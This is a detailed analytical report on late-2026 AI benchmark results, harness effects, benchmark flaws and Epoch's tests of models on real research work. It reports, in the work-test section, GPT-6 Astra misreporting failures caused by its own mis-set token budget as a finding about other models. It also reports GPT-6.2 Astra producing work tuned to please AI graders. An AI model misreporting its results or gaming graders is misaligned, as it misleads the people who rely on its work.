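The scores are consistent with this explanation. In the new coding index, Astra scored 56% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 68% on DeepSWE and 62% on SWE-Atlas-QnA, which, judging by its name, consists of questions about software. These scores average exactly 62%. If the older index also had three equally weighted tests and Artificial Analysis changed only one, Fable 5.1 would have scored about 24 points lower on the new test than on the old one, and Astra about 15 points lower. That difference would have been enough to turn Fable 5.1's three-point lead into a tie.

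The change also made the first press coverage out of date. On 4 September, LeMagIT (2026) reported that independent evaluations by Artificial Analysis and Vals AI had found no major advance, although Astra did particularly well in agentic programming, where a model uses tools to carry out a coding task. Five days later, Artificial Analysis ranked Astra joint first on both of its main indices.

### Harness and effort

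A coding agent's score reflects both the model and its harness. Artificial Analysis tests Astra in Codex and Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent. Epoch found that changing the harness alone moved SWE-bench Verified results by up to 11 percentage points, The Decoder reported. Every gap between Astra and Fable 5.1 in OpenAI's table is smaller than that.

The clearest example involving Astra is ARC-AGI-3, a test outside programming. It puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

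| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Both harnesses ran the same model. With the adapter, Astra solved nearly everything at every effort level, and for less money. Its results with the standard harness depended heavily on the effort setting, probably because it had to rebuild its understanding of the game from its own notes.

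ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result because the standard harness compares all developers' models under the same conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. The launch comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% may mix the two. If the Opus 5 figure comes from the standard harness, Astra's lead on the same harness is about 32 points instead of 70.

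A long programming session can exceed what a model can take in at once. At launch, OpenAI introduced an experimental feature in Codex that lets Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of its work. Testers using a simple common harness may therefore get less out of Astra than Codex users do, but the same could be true of Fable 5.1 and Claude Code.

*GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports a test in which each model used its own developer's harness on real-world coding tasks from the security company Endor Labs. Fable 5.1 in Claude Code produced working code in 87.2% of cases, and Astra in Codex in 82.1%. Fable 5.1 was also slightly ahead on security, by 36.9% to 34.1%. Astra improved greatly on Sol, which scored 67.6% for working code and 20.1% for security, but it still trailed Fable 5.1 even when using Codex.

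Effort settings probably explain less of the disagreement. Artificial Analysis gives Astra 43 at low effort, 52 at medium, 55 at high and 57 at max on one version of its Intelligence Index. Most published comparisons use the upper settings, where the differences are small. OpenAI's table and the ECI both use the best result at any effort setting.

### Who runs the test, and by what rule

Two testers can rank the same models differently on the same benchmark. On DeepSWE, OpenAI reported 74.1% for Astra, the new model, and 72.7% for Sol, while Artificial Analysis got 68% for Astra and 72% for Sol. OpenAI ran its models in its research environment or through its API, and Artificial Analysis used Codex.

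On Terminal-Bench 4.0, OpenAI reported a smaller lead for Astra than Artificial Analysis did, so this test doesn't suggest that OpenAI's figures favour its own model. OpenAI's table has Astra about 2 points ahead of Fable 5.1, while Artificial Analysis had it 7 points ahead in the Intelligence Index, by 59% to 52%. For the Coding Agent Index, Artificial Analysis measured Astra at 56% on the same test. The 3-point difference between Artificial Analysis's two results for Astra is larger than Astra's lead in OpenAI's table.

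The scoring rule can also change which model ranks first. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* tests whether code stays correct and clean as a project grows, with 196 checkpoints across 36 problems. Under the strictest rule, Astra passed 32 checkpoints and Sol passed 28. Under two looser rules, applied to the same runs, Sol led by 63 to 62 and by 139 to 136. Snorkel AI ranks Sol first.

Fable 5.1's safeguards block some requests, so its scores depend partly on how testers handle refusals. Artificial Analysis lists the model as "max with fallback", which probably means that another model answers when Fable 5.1 refuses. OpenAI did this on a health benchmark, with Claude Opus 5 as the substitute. Counting refusals as failures would lower Fable 5.1's score, while using a fallback credits it with some of another model's work. Few ordinary programming tasks should trigger a refusal, so the effect on coding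 scores is probably small.

### Whether cost counts

Although Astra and Fable 5.1 tied on 9 September, Astra cost less to run. At its highest effort setting, it cost $7.09 per task in the Coding Agent Index, about 60% of Fable 5.1's roughly $12. The two models have the same price per token, according to Le Recul, so the saving must come mostly from Astra using fewer tokens.

Epoch's index does not account for cost, which is reasonable for a measure of what models can do at their best. But a company that pays for thousands of coding tasks would count equal scores at 60% of the price as a clear win for Astra. Le Recul adds that the maximum setting, which most testers use, is the worst value in both companies' ranges.

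How much a user saves depends on the work. Artificial Analysis found that Astra used a third as many tokens per task as Sol, but Compagna found that Astra was slower than Sol and used more tokens on the Endor Labs tasks.

### Faults in the tests

Some of the disagreement comes from flaws in the benchmarks. On 8 October, Stewart announced Benchmark Reviews, Epoch's auditing programme. Of 15 benchmarks reviewed that autumn, Epoch verified 4, found 9 flawed and lacked enough information to judge the other 2.

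Among the tests that count towards the SWE-ECI, SWE-bench Verified has the best-documented faults. Automatic tests check whether a model's code change fixed the reported problem. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that 93 software developers helped select the problems and that three reviewed each one. Epoch has estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems still contain errors.

OpenAI, which helped create SWE-bench Verified, later audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4% of those problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly could therefore score only about 84% unless its code happened to match what the faulty tests required. The best score on Epoch's list, 83% for Claude Opus 4.7, is close to that limit. OpenAI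 also found that models had learned some of the solutions in training.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to abandon SWE-bench Verified, on which Claude models did well. But the faulty tests it found are a problem with the benchmark, not with any one model, and they make small differences between the top scores hard to interpret.

The tests can also be too lenient. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined AI-written code changes from Epoch's own runs that had passed the automatic tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve software projects reviewed the changes and would have rejected many of them. Those three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Passing the tests did not ensure acceptable work even for these small repairs, whose reference solutions average only about 17 changed lines.

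Such faults would change the order of Astra and Fable 5.1 only if they affected one model more than the other. Leaked solutions could have unequal effects because the companies use different training data. Code quality could too, if one model more often writes code that passes tests but that maintainers would reject. METR's sample predates both models, so it can't show which model's score would fall more.

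### MirrorCode

MirrorCode, a software benchmark Epoch built with METR, avoids some of these problems by setting much larger tasks. A model must recreate an entire program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read the documentation and look at example tests, but it has no internet access. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography and compression.

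A solution counts only if its output exactly matches the original program's on every test, and each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch hides an average of 34% of them from the model so that it cannot pass by storing the expected answers in a table. Epoch also grades the code in a separate environment that does not contain the original program.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* gives the example of gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.7 recreated it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch believes the job would take a human engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. The best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which Epoch considers nearly perfect, but they still count as failures under the strict rule.

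Epoch's leaderboard uses the 15 medium and large programs. Each model writes every program in two languages, usually Go and the much rarer Ada, with three attempts in each language, for a total of 90 attempts. Each attempt is limited to seven days and 10 billion tokens. All models run in the same simple harness, at high reasoning effort where possible.

Most of the programs are open source, so the originals were probably in the models' training data. Epoch AI looked for signs of memorization and found that models recreated some programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on others they had partly memorized. Memorization may have helped, but it was probably not the main reason the models succeeded.

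The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that Claude Opus 4.7 led MirrorCode with 56% when Epoch launched the benchmark, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When Astra came out, people who looked at Epoch's leaderboard reported that Astra scored below Claude Fable 5. These reports are informal and concern Fable 5 rather than 5.1, but they are consistent with Astra's lower SWE-ECI. Each of MirrorCode's 15 programs is worth 6.7 percentage points, so a model that mastered one more program than its rival would have a visible lead.

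### Why Astra trailed on the SWE-ECI

The choice of benchmarks probably explains part of Astra's deficit. Epoch's index includes Terminal-Bench 2.0, an older version of the test on which Astra did well. Updating it might bring the two models closer on the SWE-ECI, as an apparent change of tests removed a similar lead on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index.

DeepSWE and FrontierCode are in Epoch's index too, and Astra leads on both in OpenAI's figures. Epoch takes results for recent benchmarks mostly from its own runs and outside leaderboards, so it may have had less favourable figures for Astra. If its figures were similar to OpenAI's, Astra must have done worse than its rivals on other software tests. MirrorCode is the obvious candidate, since Epoch runs all models on it in the same harness and Claude models have done well on it from the start.

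There is also evidence that Fable 5.1 was better at some kinds of programming. Earlier Claude models were strong in this field too, and Fable 5.1 did better in the Endor Labs test even with each model in its own harness. But Astra led clearly on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Artificial Analysis's tests. On Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), in which models rewrite working programs in another language, Astra was third on 29 October with 67.7%, and Fable 5.1 was not in the top three.

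The effect of missing results is harder to assess. Astra had been out for 13 days when Epoch published the scores, and a single MirrorCode attempt can take a week. At the time, Epoch gave a model a field score based on as few as two benchmarks. But Fable 5.1 was only a day or two older, so there is no particular reason to think that missing results hurt Astra more.

Chance could explain some or all of a three-point gap between two such new models, but it is a less convincing explanation for a strength that has lasted several generations of Claude models. Fable 5.1 therefore probably had a small real advantage on the kinds of programming Epoch measured in September, but the evidence is too mixed to say that it was better at programming in general.

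## October to December 2026: later models overtake Astra, and a test on real work

GPT-6 Astra held first place on the general index for about two months, sharing the lead for part of that time. In early October, Epoch gave Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 167, one point more than Lee had reported for Astra. By 23 October, both models had 169. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November with a score of 174, and about a week later OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched it.

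The table shows what Epoch reported at three dates. The October column comes from Mantell and Stewart.

| Model | Mid-September | 23 October | Mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | | | 174 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | | | 174 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 169 | 169 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | | 169 | |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | | 168 | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 166 | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | | 166 | |

Opus 5.5 may never have been ahead of Astra. Its score of 167 and Astra's 166 come from different fits, and Astra's score was rising at the time. In the November fit, Astra was more likely than not the better model.

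By late October, the top five models came from three companies and were within three points of one another. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had scored 157 in early September, but Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released to the public on 13 October, scored 166. Google had not been so close to the frontier since February.

### How firm the new records are

Fable 5.2 led GPT-6 Astra by five points, compared with margins of one or two points in the summer. Epoch AI could measure a flagship model fairly well within a few months. Its list of 2 September gives Fable 5 a 90% interval from 159 to 166, about half as wide as in June, and the intervals for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were also about six points wide. If Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra each had a 90% interval of ±3 points and their errors were unrelated, the probability that Fable 5.2 was ahead would be about 97%, and it would be higher if they shared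 some of the same errors.

The tie at 174 is less certain. Epoch tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch, using only the 13 of the index's 59 benchmarks that Epoch runs itself. Results from outside leaderboards could later raise or lower the score.

These records are for general capability. Bogaart and colleagues announced Fable 5.2's score of 174 without a Math-ECI or SWE-ECI, so it is unclear from the announcement whether Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI in mathematics. In cybersecurity, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had both scored 171 in October, though Mantell and Stewart warned that some of those scores came from only a few tests.

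In mid-November, less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out, the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well at roughly 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

### Why Astra's score rose from 166 to 169

The rise probably came from new test results, which can change every score in the joint fit. Epoch's switch to a Bayesian method did not cause it, because Astra already had a score of 169 on 23 October, before Epoch adopted the method on 4 November.

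Fable 5.1 rose by two points over the same period, so most of Astra's three-point rise probably came from a change that affected the strongest models in general. The remaining point could be due to Astra's own new results or to rounding.

Fable 5.2's score of 174 is five points above Astra's revised score, a gain over 67 days that equals a pace of 27 points a year. Using Lee's 166 for Astra would give a gain of eight points, or 44 a year, but the revised score is the right baseline because it and Fable 5.2's score were both current in November.

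### Epoch's trend

Whether 27 points a year is unusual depends on what came before. Epoch AI's list includes 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026, from OpenAI's o1-mini to Fable 5. A least-squares line through their scores is

ECI = 137.3 + 14.2t

where t is the number of years since 12 September 2024. The slope agrees with Epoch AI's published figure of 14 points a year. The models are close to the line: o1 was the furthest above it, by 1.6 points, and GPT-5 Pro was the furthest below, by 2.2.

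| Model | Release | ECI | Value on the line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 166 | 165.3 | +0.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 | +6.1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November 2026 | 174 | 168.2 | +5.8 |

GPT-6 Astra was almost exactly on trend. The two November models were well above the trend, but the gap in the table is too large because the trend line is based on scores from before the autumn revision. If that revision raised the top of the scale by two or three points, Fable 5.2 was about three or four points above the trend. That is still at least twice o1's margin, and it puts Fable 5.2 roughly three months ahead of the trend.

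Bogaart and colleagues also found Fable 5.2 above the earlier trend. They mention the debate over whether AI is now speeding up AI research, but caution that the score is "just one data point". GPT-6.2 Astra provides a second, and because a rival company built it, the explanation is less likely to be a peculiarity of Anthropic's model. But both scores are subject to any errors in the index near the top of its scale. They also come from almost the same time, and measuring a change of pace requires records spread over time.

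Growth rates measured over short periods have been misleading before. Between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 Pro in October, the record rose by 3.2 points, a pace of 7 a year. Over the next six and a half months, up to GPT-5.5 Pro, it rose by 11.4 points, a pace of 21 a year. Extrapolating from either period would have been badly wrong, yet the pace over the two together was 14 points a year.

The next few records should help distinguish a faster pace from a one-time jump. If the best score keeps rising at twice the old rate, it should reach about 183 by early March 2027. If the November models were a one-time jump and the old pace resumes from their level, it should be about 179. If those models were early and progress returns to the old trend line, the best score would be around 175.

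The older rate of 6 points a year, for models without reasoning, covers two very different years, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The record for these models barely moved in the first year, from 126.2 to 126.5, then rose 11 points to 137.6 in the second. Models without reasoning were therefore already improving much faster by the time reasoning models appeared, so the contrast between 6 and 14 probably overstates how much reasoning alone contributed.

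### Other tests of the two leaders

Artificial Analysis did not find a tie, and on 17 November ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on its Intelligence Index, behind Fable 5.2 but ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (60) and Opus 5.5 (59). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, points out that Fable 5.2 leads only at its maximum effort setting, and that the two are level at 62 when Fable 5.2 runs one step lower.

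GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 professional tasks that Kan, Megalaa and colleagues developed with 14 specialist data companies (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). The tasks cover 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and software engineering. Kan and colleagues deliberately left out fields such as government and real estate, where they expect frontier models to matter less, so the benchmark favours difficult technical problems.

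Even so, Kan and colleagues call GPT-6.2 Astra "bad" at software engineering. Lee had found the same pattern in September, when GPT-6 Astra led overall but trailed in software. Because the two findings come from different tests and different versions of the model, Epoch's choice of software benchmarks is less likely to be the whole reason for the September result.

Mowshowitz raises a problem that would affect any index of this kind, which is that a model may do better on automatically graded tests than at real work. The users' reactions collected in the review suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. It also seems very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user intended. The reactions are not a representative sample, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded part of the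 point at launch when he said the company had more work to do on making the models "nice to work with".

However, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% on GDPx's alignment tasks, which test whether a model behaves as it should. The previous best was 9.3%, by Fable 5.2. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where GPT-6.2 Astra asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Both observations may be right, since a model can be careful about permissions and still misread an assignment.

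### Epoch tests the models on its own work

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented the models as "a new standard for professional work". Epoch was well placed to check this kind of claim because it could give models its own employees' work and judge the results as it would an employee's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met Epoch's standard for employees.

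The idea came from an attempt in February 2026 by Anson Ho, a senior Epoch researcher, to automate his own job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed choosing tasks people regularly do at work, judging how well AI does them, and repeating the exercise to track improvement. The judgement would be partly subjective, like the risk ratings that safety testers give models. AI failed all of Ho's tasks, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

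Hong's November study followed a larger round in October, which tested the previous generation of models. Mantell and Stewart describe its design. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas:

- designing graphics
- writing short research reports
- building interactive data tools
- researching AI data centers
- planning research

Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, as well as its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

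Epoch graded the work against a rubric of the requirements it would expect an employee's work to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%. The work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a human had submitted it.

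A model that scores 65% on a rubric may still complete few tasks without a fault. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It would meet all ten about once in 75 attempts. To complete half of such tasks without a fault, it would need a 93% chance on each requirement. Real requirements are not independent, and some matter more than others, but a model can still improve a lot on a rubric before it produces much work that nobody has to correct.

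Hong and colleagues add that models may be earning the easier points. In research planning, for instance, the models suggested promising directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

#### How the models failed

GPT-6 Astra's most revealing failure came in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' capabilities. It could run the experiment but did not identify its own set-up as the cause of the result. A reader who saw only the finished report could easily have believed the finding.

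Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to work from, but it produced a chart with so much information that it was hard to understand. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. The examples contained no explicit rule about how much to leave out, so the model had to infer it.

The strongest models generally did best at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to use judgement or recognize a pattern from examples. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

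Ethan Mollick, who tried the newer Fable 5.2 before its release, describes problems similar to these failures of the October models. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. It often works at an expert's level, but in parts of many tasks it is still well behind people. Mollick finds these gaps harder to describe than those of earlier models because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts.

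### What a high ECI means for work

The ECI and the work test reward different things. On most benchmarks in the index, a model that gets 65% of the answers right receives credit for each right answer. An employer who receives a report that meets 65% of the requirements has to find and fix the rest. The report can still save time if checking and correcting it is quicker than writing it from scratch. But finding a mistake such as GPT-6 Astra's token budget may take nearly as much expertise as doing the experiment.

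A high ECI is still informative about a model's performance on real work. Older results from the Remote Labor Index allow a rough comparison. The index covers paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and web development, and human evaluators compare each AI result with a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the share of projects on which the AI's work was at least as good as the professional's. The ECI scores are from Epoch AI's list of 2 September.

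| Model | ECI | Freelance projects at least as good as the professional's |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162 | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 159 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 158 | 8.3% |

Fable 5 had the highest ECI and was also the best at freelance work by a wide margin. It scored less than five points above Opus 4.8 on the index but succeeded on nearly twice as many projects. The other two models ranked in the reverse order on freelance work, which is unsurprising because their ECIs differ by only one point. When the benchmark first came out, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Part of the improvement since then comes from better software around the models, so it can't all be attributed to the capabilities that the index measures.

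Even Fable 5 failed to match the professional on five projects out of six. Three models are also far too few to show how index points translate into finished work, and the relation may well change as models approach the professional's standard. In October, GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index, yet the two were about equal on the tasks in Epoch's round that month. With 11 tasks and one attempt at each, the round could easily have missed a real difference.

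A video game shows more clearly how performance can fall as a task gets harder. Mantell and Stewart report results from SpireClimb, Epoch's test on the strategy game Slay the Spire, which requires a long series of decisions. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at base difficulty but 17% at the hardest level, where the best human players win an estimated 85%. If tested only at base difficulty, the model would have seemed to have mastered the game. GPT-6.1 Sol, which scores one point lower on the ECI, won 20% at the hardest level.

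#### One employer and few tasks

Epoch's finding applies most directly to organisations that do similar work. Epoch is a small research institute whose tasks demand independent judgement and a particular house style. A company with more routine work might find that the same models already meet its standard. Other jobs depend on physical work or on dealing with people, which these tasks don't test. The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, so its low success rates support Epoch's conclusion, but they come from older models than those Hong tested.

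Epoch also chose the tasks, wrote the requirements and judged the results. It is best placed to judge what it would accept, but outsiders would find its standard hard to reproduce, and another employer might accept a chart that Epoch considers cluttered.

The choice of tasks also makes complete success less likely. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually made a good enough chart on its first attempt, and Epoch has since automated part of that work. If researchers remove each task once AI can do it, only work that AI cannot yet do will remain, and the average score may stay well below 100% even as AI takes over more of the institute's work. The number of retired tasks is then as important a measure of progress as the score.

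The test was also strict because the October models had one attempt and no help, while a new employee can ask a colleague what a chart is for and usually gets comments on a first draft. Some of the models might have met the standard after a round of feedback, which is how many people use AI at work. The test measured whether AI could replace an Epoch employee on a task, and a model that fails it may still make that employee considerably faster.
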